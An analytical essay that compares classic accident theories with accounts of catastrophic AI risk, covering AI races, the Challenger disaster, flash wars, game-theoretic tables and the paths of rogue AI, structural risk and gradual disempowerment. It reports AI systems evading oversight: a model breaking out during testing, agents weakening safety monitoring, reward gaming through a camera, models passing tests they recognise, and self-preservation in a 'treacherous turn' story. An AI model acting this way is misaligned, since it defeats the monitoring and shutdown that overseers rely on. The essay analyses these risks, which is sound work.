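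Outsiders disagreed about how serious the change was. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund were also critical at first, but they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred honesty to a promise the company would not keep. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic issued three more versions by the end of May 2026, which makes it easy to forget the original.

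Weaker promises do not always lead to weaker practice. In October 2026, Anthropic met one of its new goals almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The goal was for its automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards to match what outside participants in its bug bounty could find. In November, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

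OpenAI has also both loosened and tightened its safety rules. It added a clause that lets it lower its requirements if a rival releases a model first, according to The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026). Then, in July 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for about two weeks, put its largest training run on hold and required closer monitoring when training its most capable models. Later in August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a safety law it had opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

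OpenAI had not monitored the escaped model in this way because it had underestimated what the model could do. This suggests that an AI company can drift toward failure without weakening its safety practices, because the limit of safety moves closer as its models become more capable.

Evidence about the rest of the industry is also mixed. In July 2026, NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) described a review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, writes that the AI Safety Index, published that same week by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, found companies reversing their bans on military use and their positions on red lines. The two articles may describe the same review, so they may not be independent evidence.

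In December, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors and form internal monitoring teams by the end of the year. They also agreed to have minimum standards for technical safety controls in place by the end of January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

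Some of the new measures followed an accident or pressure from government, and Rasmussen's model implies that they will last only while pressure against cost-cutting continues. OpenAI's monitoring is a good test of this because it adds roughly 20% to the computing needed, an expense that managers can see every day, while much of its benefit will be accidents that never happen.

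## Competitive pressure, the AI race and the Challenger disaster

A safety measure that increases a company's computing use by 20% is harder to keep if a rival doesn't use it. This competitive pressure is part of the AI race, one of the four sources of risk in the overview. Hendrycks and colleagues consider failing to stop such races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, ahead of organizational accidents.

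### How the race works

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* draws its main argument from game theory. In a collective action problem, everyone makes the choice that seems best individually, and everyone ends up worse off. A developer that spends three more months testing a model may lose customers to one that does not, so even a company that would prefer to go slowly speeds up. The paper gives the example of Microsoft, which launched an AI search engine in February 2023. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that a race was starting that day, and within weeks the company's chatbot had threatened users.

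Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that natural selection applies to AI. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, evolution occurs wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics, and spread at different rates. AI systems meet all three conditions, because developers build many kinds, base new models on the most successful old ones, and copy their rivals. They expect selection to favor "selfish" AIs, meaning those that expand their influence at people's expense. For example, an AI that tries not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it.

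This definition of selfishness is so broad that it covers an AI that takes over someone's job without having any concept of a human. It would also cover the power loom. The argument works only if competition favors AIs that deceive people or resist being switched off. That could happen where deception is profitable and hard to detect, but customers will usually avoid an agent they catch lying.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that developers have little choice about what they select. They point out that OpenAI began as a nonprofit and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise money. Some of its safety-focused employees left to form Anthropic, which later decided it had to sell products too. These examples show competition changing companies, which is closer to the pressures on organizations that Rasmussen described than to selection among AIs.

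Safety engineering has a smaller part in the argument. The textbook's chapter on the subject lists competitive pressure as one of six systemic factors, along with regulation, social pressure, faith in technological fixes, the cost of safety, and safety culture. Hendrycks explains that rivals may cut corners, and that one organization with low standards can lead others to lower theirs. He refers readers to his chapter on collective action problems for the details. The argument thus uses game theory to explain why people cut corners and accident research to explain what can happen as a result.

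Safety work can put a company at a disadvantage to its rivals. Making a model easier to understand takes staff and computing power, may delay its release, and could make it less capable. A company with no rivals would face the same drawbacks but would not lose customers because of them.

### The Pinto, the 737 MAX and Bhopal

Hendrycks and colleagues describe three disasters from other industries to show that competition contributes to disasters. The first is the Ford Pinto, a small car that Ford planned to design and build in 25 months because imported cars were taking its customers. The fuel tank sat near the rear bumper and could explode in a collision, and a jury later found Ford liable for deaths and injuries. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz argued in 1991 that parts of this story were a myth. Other American cars of the period had their tanks in a similar place, and the Pinto's overall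 death rate was close to that of other small cars, although it did worse than average in fires after rear-end collisions. Competition may explain why Ford hurried, but the tank's placement was common in the industry, so hurry can't fully explain it.

The evidence that competition contributed is stronger for the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing wanted to match a more fuel-efficient aircraft from Airbus, and the larger engines it chose changed how the plane handled. It added software that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. False readings set off the software in two crashes, which killed 346 people. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives found that pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. Indonesian investigators listed nine factors behind the first crash, including a badly calibrated sensor, and competition was not among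 them. The two accounts are compatible, because the investigators mainly explained why the aircraft dived, while the committee also asked why Boeing had built it that way.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that Union Carbide's subsidiary at Bhopal neglected maintenance and training as profits fell, which people often blame on competition. In the 2005 review they cite, Edward Broughton writes instead that competition led the company to make dangerous ingredients at the plant, including the chemical that leaked. The later cuts came when Indian farmers, short of money after crop failures, bought less pesticide. By 1984 the plant was running at about a quarter of capacity, and the company was preparing to sell it. A business with a shrinking market might have made the same cuts without any rivals, so Bhopal is weak evidence about the effects of races.

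### The Challenger disaster

Hendrycks and colleagues use the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to show that catastrophes happen even without much competitive pressure. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven crew members.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. Burning gas escaped through a joint near the bottom of the right-hand booster, and the shuttle's large fuel tank ruptured. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the problem to a faulty design. NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, first failed to recognize the flaw, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it as a risk of flying.

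According to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol recognized the problem with the solid rocket booster joint early enough to redesign it. NASA instead chose a 27-month program of corrections and kept flying in the meantime, and nobody suggested grounding the shuttles.

The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned in a conference call that the seals might not work in unusually cold weather. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's management then recommended launching over the objections of 15 of its engineers, as the Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast* reported. The NASA managers on the call did not pass the warning to their superiors, and nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call.

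### Pressure to launch

NASA had promised since the start of the shuttle program to make spaceflight routine and economical, which required frequent flights. In 1985 it was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990. It reached a rate of nine in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986, a number the Rogers Commission thought it could not have achieved.

The strain affected both equipment and staff. NASA had received only 32,000 of the 50,000 spare parts it needed, so technicians took about 45 parts from other shuttles to prepare Challenger. Some contract staff at the Kennedy Space Center worked at least 72 hours a week. On January 6, fatigue contributed to a serious incident in which another shuttle lost liquid oxygen less than five minutes before its planned liftoff.

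The flights were also too close together for NASA to learn from one before launching the next. It held Challenger's main readiness review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors finished examining that shuttle's boosters and found erosion of an O-ring in the same kind of joint that would fail on Challenger. This finding was available to a lower-level review the day before the launch, but it came too late for the main one. An AI company that starts training its next model before investigating incidents with the last one could make the same mistake.

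The House committee concluded that the push for 24 flights a year "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations". The Rogers Commission emphasized poor communication, but the committee found that information about the joints had reached every level of shuttle management. In the committee's view, managers made poor technical decisions for several years despite having this information.

### Mistake or misconduct?

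Diane Vaughan's research led her to a third conclusion, that the accident resulted from mistake, not misconduct. According to Vaughan, the commission's findings and the press coverage had suggested that managers coldly calculated the risks and broke rules to launch on time.

She blamed the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how this happened with the O-rings. Engineers added heat-resistant putty as a further seal, the shuttles kept returning, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. By the time the engineers warned about the cold, NASA was in effect asking them to prove that flying was unsafe, and they did not have enough data to persuade the managers. NASA should have required proof that flying was safe.

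Schedule pressure is only part of Vaughan's explanation. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of her book on a US government patient-safety site, stresses two other causes: different groups kept their knowledge to themselves, and people explained away test results they did not want. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan thought the same culture lasted until the loss of Columbia in 2003.

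The remedy depends on whether the problem is a mistake or misconduct. If an AI company's managers hide a danger they understand, penalties and whistleblower protections should help. If they sincerely believe a recurring problem is harmless because nothing has gone wrong yet, the threat of punishment won't change their minds, but the outsiders whom Dekker recommends bringing in might.

### Was NASA free of competition?

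The space race with the Soviet Union had largely faded by 1986, as Hendrycks and colleagues say, but the House committee's findings show that NASA still faced competitive pressure. Congress and the administration wanted the shuttle's prices to be internationally competitive, at a time when Europe's Ariane rocket was launching commercial satellites. The committee blamed pressure to turn NASA into a "quasicompetitive business operation" for shifting its priorities from safety to productivity. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize that NASA's concern with the pace of launches overrode safety, but they wrongly describe this as happening in the "absence of competitive pressure".

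Thiokol also had a commercial reason to please NASA. It had held the booster contract exclusively since 1973, was negotiating a new one, and had just learned that NASA planned to invite competitors. A NASA official told the Los Angeles Times that the company was not pleased, but declined to say whether this affected its advice to launch. These facts do not prove that commercial interest influenced Thiokol's decision.

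However, the Rogers Commission questioned everyone with a key role in the launch decision and found no outside pressure to launch that day. This supports the overview's case only a little, because NASA's managers had by then worked under the flight schedule for years and did not need outsiders to remind them of it.

The overview also cites Sverdlovsk and Three Mile Island as examples of accidents without competition. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Poor maintenance and a failure to follow procedure released it, but the Soviet Union was producing anthrax there because of an arms race. Three Mile Island is a better example, since we don't need competition to explain why a warning memo moved between departments for months.

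CAIS's distinction between race and accident therefore helps sort remedies, but the two are not independent causes. A race can create a hazard, as at Sverdlovsk, or weaken the defenses against it, as at Boeing. Accidents would still happen if the race ended. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that nations might eventually develop advanced AI in a single joint project, like the physics laboratory CERN. This would remove the rivals, but the project could still have political deadlines, a tight budget and a promise to make its technology routine. NASA, a public agency, had many of the same problems in 1986.

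### Flash wars

In the military AI race, Hendrycks and colleagues warn of a "flash war", in which automated weapons escalate a conflict before anyone can intervene. In their story, a new weapon gives its targets less time to respond, so each side hands more control over retaliation to AI. One system then malfunctions, wrongly detects an attack, and strikes back. The other side's systems retaliate, and the war ends before people understand how it started.

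"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" bases the idea on the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when about a trillion dollars of stock value vanished in minutes and soon returned. The paper attributes the crash to trading algorithms that amplified ordinary fluctuations. US regulators found a less ordinary trigger, an investment firm's algorithm that was selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts at a speed that depended on trading volume and not on price. High-speed traders passed the contracts back and forth, which increased the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. Prices began to recover after the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds.

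The crash fits Perrow's theory well. Each program did roughly what its designers intended, but together the programs produced a result that none of the designers expected, too quickly for people to stop it. The five-second pause worked by adding slack to a tightly coupled system, but two armies at war have no equivalent of the exchange to impose a pause.

The overview's flash war fits the idea of a normal accident less well. It has tight coupling, but its interactions are simple. One sensor fails, and after the first strike everything works as designed, since the other side really is under attack. Leveson's account of the Mars lander, in which a controller acts correctly on a false picture of the world, describes this better. A flash war would be closer to a normal accident if several small faults combined, for instance if one side jammed a radar during an exercise and the other side's software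 classified the jamming as preparation for an attack.

The race adds a reason, missing from Perrow's theory, for the coupling to keep getting tighter. A chemical company can add slack to its plant if it is willing to pay for it, but a general who makes retaliation wait for human approval may fear losing the weapons before the approval arrives. Human delay has been valuable, however. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The overview recommends that nuclear-armed countries promise to leave any launch decision to a human, which would be easier for each country if the others did the same.

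### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The war between Iran and a US-Israeli alliance, which began on February 28, 2026, provides more recent evidence about AI in combat, though for choosing targets rather than automatic retaliation. Maven, a system made by the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The average was one every 86 seconds, although many people may have been reviewing targets at once.

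One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The cause is still in dispute. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

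Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

If outdated intelligence was the main cause, more accurate software might have selected the same building. A human reviewer could have caught the error, but only with newer information and enough time to check it. The speed that makes such a system attractive in a war also leaves less time for checking. So far, this explanation is plausible but not an official finding.

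### When would leaders risk extinction?

One of the overview's examples of a race concerns leaders who expect to lose a war. Automating their weapons would bring a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI and causing extinction, while not automating them would bring a 99% chance of defeat. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that rational leaders may accept the 10% risk of extinction.

Whether they should depends on how bad defeat would be. Let E be the harm of extinction and D the harm of defeat. If automating removes any chance of defeat, its expected harm is 0.1E, compared with 0.99D for refraining. Automating is then better only if:

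0.1E < 0.99D, which means D > 0.101E

Defeat therefore has to be more than about a tenth as bad as extinction. If automating still left a 50% chance of defeat whenever extinction did not occur, defeat would have to be nearly a fifth as bad.

Few, if any, past defeats seem to meet this standard for a whole nation. Germany and Japan recovered within decades of their defeat in 1945, whereas extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations from existing. But a dictator who expects to be executed after losing might see little difference between defeat and extinction. The leaders in the example may be rational only in the sense that they are protecting themselves.

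The calculation also leaves out the risk from the opponent's AI. The table below gives the expected harm to one side, on a scale where extinction counts as 100 and defeat as 30. Under the table's assumptions, each side that automates adds an independent 10% chance of extinction. If humanity survives, a side that automated alone always wins, and if both or neither automated, each side is equally likely to lose.

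| | Opponent refrains | Opponent automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | 15 | 37 |
| **Automate** | 10 | 31 |

Each side does better by automating, whatever the other does. But if both automate, each faces an expected harm of 31, compared with 15 if neither does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a collective action problem.

The result changes if defeat counts as 15 instead of 30. If the opponent refrains, refraining then gives an expected harm of 7.5, compared with 10 for automating. If the opponent automates, the figures are 23.5 for refraining and about 25 for automating. Neither side therefore has a reason to race. A credible promise to treat the loser well could partly substitute for a treaty by making defeat less frightening.

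### Arguments for and against racing

Advocates of racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) tend to describe losing as very bad. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines AGI as AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of thinking. It quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicted that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in a race with China, and the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls it imperative for the United States and its allies to win.

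The case for racing assumes that AGI is possible soon, that it would let whoever controlled it dominate everyone else, that domination by an authoritarian rival would be terrible, and that the rival is racing or probably will. Supporters add that AGI could bring cures and economic growth, which are better to have sooner. They also argue that slowing down would not help safety much, because researchers need advanced models to study and to use as assistants.

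Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this view as a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, each side gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 points instead of 3.

They object that these payoffs leave out much of the danger. Racing makes it more likely that AI will escape human control or that someone will use it to seize power. A country might also start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI first. Other risks build up more slowly, through repeated disruptions to society or a gradual transfer of power to machines. They argue that these risks rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest.

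The danger does not have to be enormous to change each side's incentives. If it took 2 points from a side that raced alone, racing alone would be worth 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Each side would then prefer restraint as long as it expected the other to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be justified against a rival that was certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible. A country's behavior also influences its rival, so a country that races to avoid losing may lead its rival to race too.

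They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, and they recommend international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence. Their argument that racing increases the risks is persuasive, but it is less decisive about how large those risks are, since several separate dangers could still add up to a small total. Someone who thinks that AGI is fairly safe and that China is determined to build it could accept most of their reasoning and still want to race.

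Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also did not think that a race to AGI was under way in 2025, whereas the overview had described a frenzied race two years earlier. Much of this disagreement comes from how each defines a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a country or company as racing only if it acts mainly to reach AGI before others. For Hendrycks and colleagues, competition that leads companies to neglect safety is enough. NASA in the 1980s would fit the second definition better than the first.

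### Proposals to pace development

By late 2026, some leading competitors were themselves proposing limits on the race. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limit would rise over time, but companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each stage. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

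Such an agreement could change the incentives in a prisoner's dilemma, because a careful company would no longer fall behind. But each company would need a way to verify that the others were complying. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words, so lower perplexity means better predictions.

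Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a perplexity limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. This could make a model much better at hacking without making it much better at predicting text, so companies could keep racing while staying within the limit.

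Kaplan's objections apply to the measure, not to the idea of a limit. A harder problem is that an agreement among American companies would not reassure a government that fears losing to China. That would require Chinese developers to join and both governments to have a way to verify the results.

The Challenger investigation suggests a simpler rule that could accompany such limits. The Rogers Commission wanted NASA to complete a list of mandatory inspections after each flight before launching the next. AI companies could agree to finish investigating serious incidents with one model before releasing a more capable one. An auditor could check compliance without deciding how far a model exceeds human ability. The rule would also help a company with no close rivals, since it could still rush itself, as NASA did by setting a schedule that left too little time to inspect its boosters.

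## What the borrowed theories share, and how they compare with other accounts of AI catastrophe

CAIS borrowed five main theories of how accidents happen:

| Theory | Cause of accidents | Unit of analysis | Main remedy | Route to irreversible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accident theory (Perrow) | Small failures interact in a complex, tightly coupled system | One system, such as a plant | Simplify the system, add slack or abandon it | None in the theory; it depends on what the system can release |
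| High-reliability theory (the Berkeley researchers) | People miss small errors or explain them away | An organization or one of its units | Habits such as reporting near misses and letting anyone stop work | None |
| Swiss cheese model (Reason) | Holes in several defenses line up, often because of latent conditions | An organization's defenses | Fix latent conditions and use different kinds of safeguard | None |
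| STAMP (Leveson) | Controllers fail to keep a system within safe limits | The control structure, from regulators to machines | Better limits, feedback and models of the process | Loss of control, if nobody can regain it |
| Drift into failure (Rasmussen and Dekker) | Small, reasonable steps move work toward danger | An organization or industry over years | Make the limits visible and bring in outsiders | Slow loss of the ability to recover |

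All five theories trace accidents to conditions that existed before anyone made the final mistake, and none requires anyone to intend harm. They also assume a passive hazard, such as steam, which can burst a pipe but doesn't search for the weakest one. Researchers developed the theories mostly from disasters that people survived and could investigate, such as Chernobyl, so they didn't have to explain why humanity could never recover. That is probably why the last column has so little in it.

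The theories differ in what they imply for an AI developer deciding whether to add a second automated monitor to its agents. On Reason's model, the monitor is worth having if it catches what the first one misses. Perrow would worry that the two monitors could interact in unexpected ways. Leveson would ask who acts on an alarm and whether it arrives in time, and Dekker would ask whether anyone will still be reading the logs in a year. A developer could follow most of this advice at once, but Perrow and the Berkeley researchers contradict each other on whether good management can keep a complex, tightly coupled system free of serious accidents.

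### When the hazard can act on its safeguards

CAIS stops relying on accident theory when it turns to rogue AI. It explains this risk by an AI's goals, its pursuit of power and its ability to deceive people, rather than by complexity, coupling or safety culture. In the overview, Hendrycks and colleagues write that malicious actors, competitive pressure and organizational accidents accompany many high-risk technologies, while the risk of rogue AI is unique to AI. They consider it a more technical problem than the others and admit that the mechanisms they propose for it are more speculative.

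The Center for AI Safety calls power-seeking AIs with goals different from ours "uniquely adversarial". Oil spills and nuclear contamination are hard to clean up, but a rogue AI might also resist efforts to contain it, for instance by storing copies of itself in case people shut it down.

Most safeguards depend on information about the system they protect, so a system that can change this information can defeat them. In the overview's simplest example, researchers were training a robot arm to grasp a ball and judged its success through a camera. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball so that it only seemed to be holding the ball. Unlike the indicator light at Three Mile Island, which also misled people, the robot was rewarded in training for doing so.

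Tests become much less informative if a dangerous AI can recognize them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has dangerous goals. If a test catches 95% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one, a pass reduces the chance to about 0.6%. But if every dangerous model recognizes the test and behaves safely during it, the chance stays at 10% no matter how many times the model passes.

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate this with a story called "Treacherous Turn". A company runs many safety tests on a new model and retrains it until it passes them all. The model has learned to act as the company wants, but it still has a goal of preserving itself. It starts to pursue its own aims only once people depend on it so heavily that switching it off would be extremely disruptive. Unlike the executives who ignored a warning in the overview's story about the overruled chief risk officer,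 this company takes testing seriously but still fails.

Accident theory is still relevant to this company. The company treated each failed test as a fault to remove, whereas a high-reliability organization would have treated it as a near miss and tried to find out why the model behaved that way. The company also let its customers lose the slack they would need to manage without the model. But to learn why the model failed, the company would need a way to identify the model's goals, which no theory of organizations provides.

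The overview also describes a kind of drift that happens inside the AI. People first want money for what it buys, but some come to want it for its own sake. Hendrycks and colleagues call this intrinsification, and suggest that an AI that keeps gaining power while pursuing its goals might also come to want power for its own sake. This drift could happen without any change in the company's procedures, so an inspector comparing them with last year's could miss it.

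An AI can interfere with its safeguards without having a hidden plan. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. An agent that is only trying to finish a job may treat a monitor like any other obstacle.

Engineers have long had to deal with opponents, so "unique" is a bit too strong. Banks divide duties among employees because a trusted employee may steal, and burglars look for the weakest window. Even bacteria, which have no intentions, evolve resistance to antibiotics. AI is unusual because the product itself could be the opponent, and the skills that make it useful, such as planning and writing software, would also help it get past its safeguards.

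To keep AI under control, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend more technical research on AI overseers that other AIs can't easily fool, models that report honestly on their internal states, better ways to see inside models, and methods for removing hidden dangerous abilities. Some of their other advice resembles accident prevention. They would keep AI out of places where shutting it down would be very disruptive, such as critical infrastructure, have countries set up a shared off-switch, and make cloud companies legally liable for unsafe agents on their hardware. Perrow and the Berkeley researchers would recognize these measures, which preserve slack and a way to stop the AI, but they work only while the AI can't get around them.

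### Misaligned superintelligence

The best-known account of AI catastrophe starts from this kind of opponent. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces it to AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's early informal writings and credits Bostrom with making it systematic. The account relies on two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. In Bostrom's thought experiment, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips kills people to stop them from switching it off, or because their bodies contain useful material.

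As Kasirzadeh explains the argument, a superintelligence's advantage would keep growing, because each computer it acquired would make it better at acquiring the next and leave people less able to intervene. Predators that eat too many prey, by contrast, eventually go hungry, which limits their numbers. The AI's growing advantage could by itself lead to permanent loss, and the process could begin in a well-run company with no rivals.

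Bostrom wrote in 2002 that "we might make a mistake" in choosing the goals of the first superintelligence. An accident theorist would ask what kind of organization was building it, because a company whose engineers can halt a training run and whose managers hear about odd results seems less likely to make that mistake than one where nobody is watching. Such differences play little part in the superintelligence argument, which implies that careful management can't make up for not knowing how to give an AI the right goals. Its main recommendation is therefore to solve that problem before building the AI.

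The two accounts also differ on warnings. Accident researchers generally expect smaller failures before a large one, even if people don't recognize them as warnings. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have a reason to behave well until it could win, so a period without incidents would not show that it was safe. OpenAI has published examples of misbehavior which show that current agents do give warnings, but a more capable agent might learn to hide its misbehavior.

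### Structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse, because both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm. Their example is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but it had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

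Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the risk would have been much lower if one person had behaved differently. If not, they look for a structural cause, as someone studying an avalanche might ask why the slope was so steep rather than which skier set it off. AI can also worsen structural conditions. If it helped countries find one another's hidden missiles and submarines, a government that feared losing its weapons might escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war could happen without any AI malfunctioning or even taking part in the fighting.

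Zwetsloot and Dafoe's criticism applies much more to accident-focused safety research than to the theories CAIS borrowed. Rasmussen had already traced accidents up to government policy, and the Uber crash seems to fit his account. For a case like this, the accident theories also give more practical advice. An analyst using STPA would ask who could disable the brake, who had to approve that, and what would replace the brake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend shared norms and institutions for situations in which no company or country can safely be careful alone.

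The missile example is harder for accident theory to explain, because nothing fails. The software is meant to find submarines more accurately. An analyst could describe nuclear deterrence as a control system and its collapse as a loss, but the explanation would come from the study of war rather than accidents. The breadth of structural risk as a category makes it hard to define. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* acknowledges that the category has vague boundaries if structural risks are simply those where structural causes are especially important.

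In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger says he thinks even the word "accident" is misleading, because it suggests an unpredictable event and so excuses developers who ignored an obvious danger. Several readers disagreed. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Another reader recalled that Leveson defines an accident roughly as an unplanned and undesired loss, which doesn't imply that nobody foresaw it.

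Krueger called Shah's argument a good point but worried that blaming developers would suggest that the solution is more careful developers, when incentives push them to be less careful. This is a better objection than the one about excuses, and it would apply to a company that borrowed only the advice about safety culture. It doesn't apply to Rasmussen or Leveson, whose theories include those incentives. CAIS is partly responsible for its own difficulty here, because its overview labels organizational risks "accidental" and puts competition in a separate category.

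### Accumulating harms

Kasirzadeh contrasts the sudden takeover with a slower route, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until one more shock causes a collapse. In an imagined example set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch their citizens constantly, and fake media have made it hard to agree on what is true. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents at once. Markets crash, people riot, governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

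This is close to the textbook's argument that humanity could drift toward an existential risk, but Kasirzadeh describes the process in more detail. A disturbance begins in one place, spreads through connections between economic, political and military systems, grows through feedback, and pushes the whole system past a threshold. The accident theories are better at explaining why the power companies were so easy to attack. An investigator using them would look for postponed repairs, ignored warnings, and safeguards that all relied on the same software. The theories are less helpful in explaining why frightened people no longer believed official instructions, which matters just as much in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

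The remedies therefore differ too. Kasirzadeh recommends a network of oversight bodies that each watch one sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do, alongside central control of the most advanced AI. A company with an excellent safety culture might still not know that its product was adding to a danger created by other industries.

Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is much more connected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would last. Most of the disrupted supply chains recovered, though recovery from a worldwide collapse could be much slower because no unaffected countries would be left to send help. To show that recovery would never happen, Kasirzadeh would need a further cause,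 such as a war or a pathogen that killed nearly everyone.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains more fully why people might never recover their influence. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Labor receives about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and army. States that live on oil income depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

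If AI did nearly all this work, people could lose their influence without any AI trying to take it. Even the cruelest governments have needed soldiers, who might refuse an order, but a government with automated forces would not need them. Attempts to solve one problem could make another worse. For example, if the state shared out the profits from AI, people would have money to live on, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed them.

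This supplies the explanation missing from the idea of drift. People can relearn lost skills, but a government or company that has no use for those skills may not give them the chance. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might eventually be unable to get land, energy or even food while the economy is still growing.

In this account, people could lose their influence without any accident. Each AI could do exactly what its user asked, and every company could pass inspection. STAMP comes closest to covering this case, since an analyst could list the loss of human influence among the losses to prevent and trace how feedback from voters and workers weakens. But the idea of listing it would have to come from outside STAMP. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring people's influence, limiting how much influence AI systems accumulate, strengthening human control of institutions, and finding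 ways to keep whole societies aligned with human interests. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the loss of human influence.

Accident theory implies that the transition would probably not be so smooth. A country that had handed its hospitals and power stations to AI and dismissed the human staff would probably have serious accidents. These could kill many people, but they could also prevent the permanent outcome by showing everyone else the dangers of such dependence while they could still reduce it.

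Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly objects that both gradual accounts, Kasirzadeh's and that of Kulveit and colleagues, describe feedback that makes the danger worse but none that would slow it, so society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that people would form movements, demand laws and fight over AI, perhaps long before it was powerful enough to displace them. They might act on what they expected AI to become, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money.

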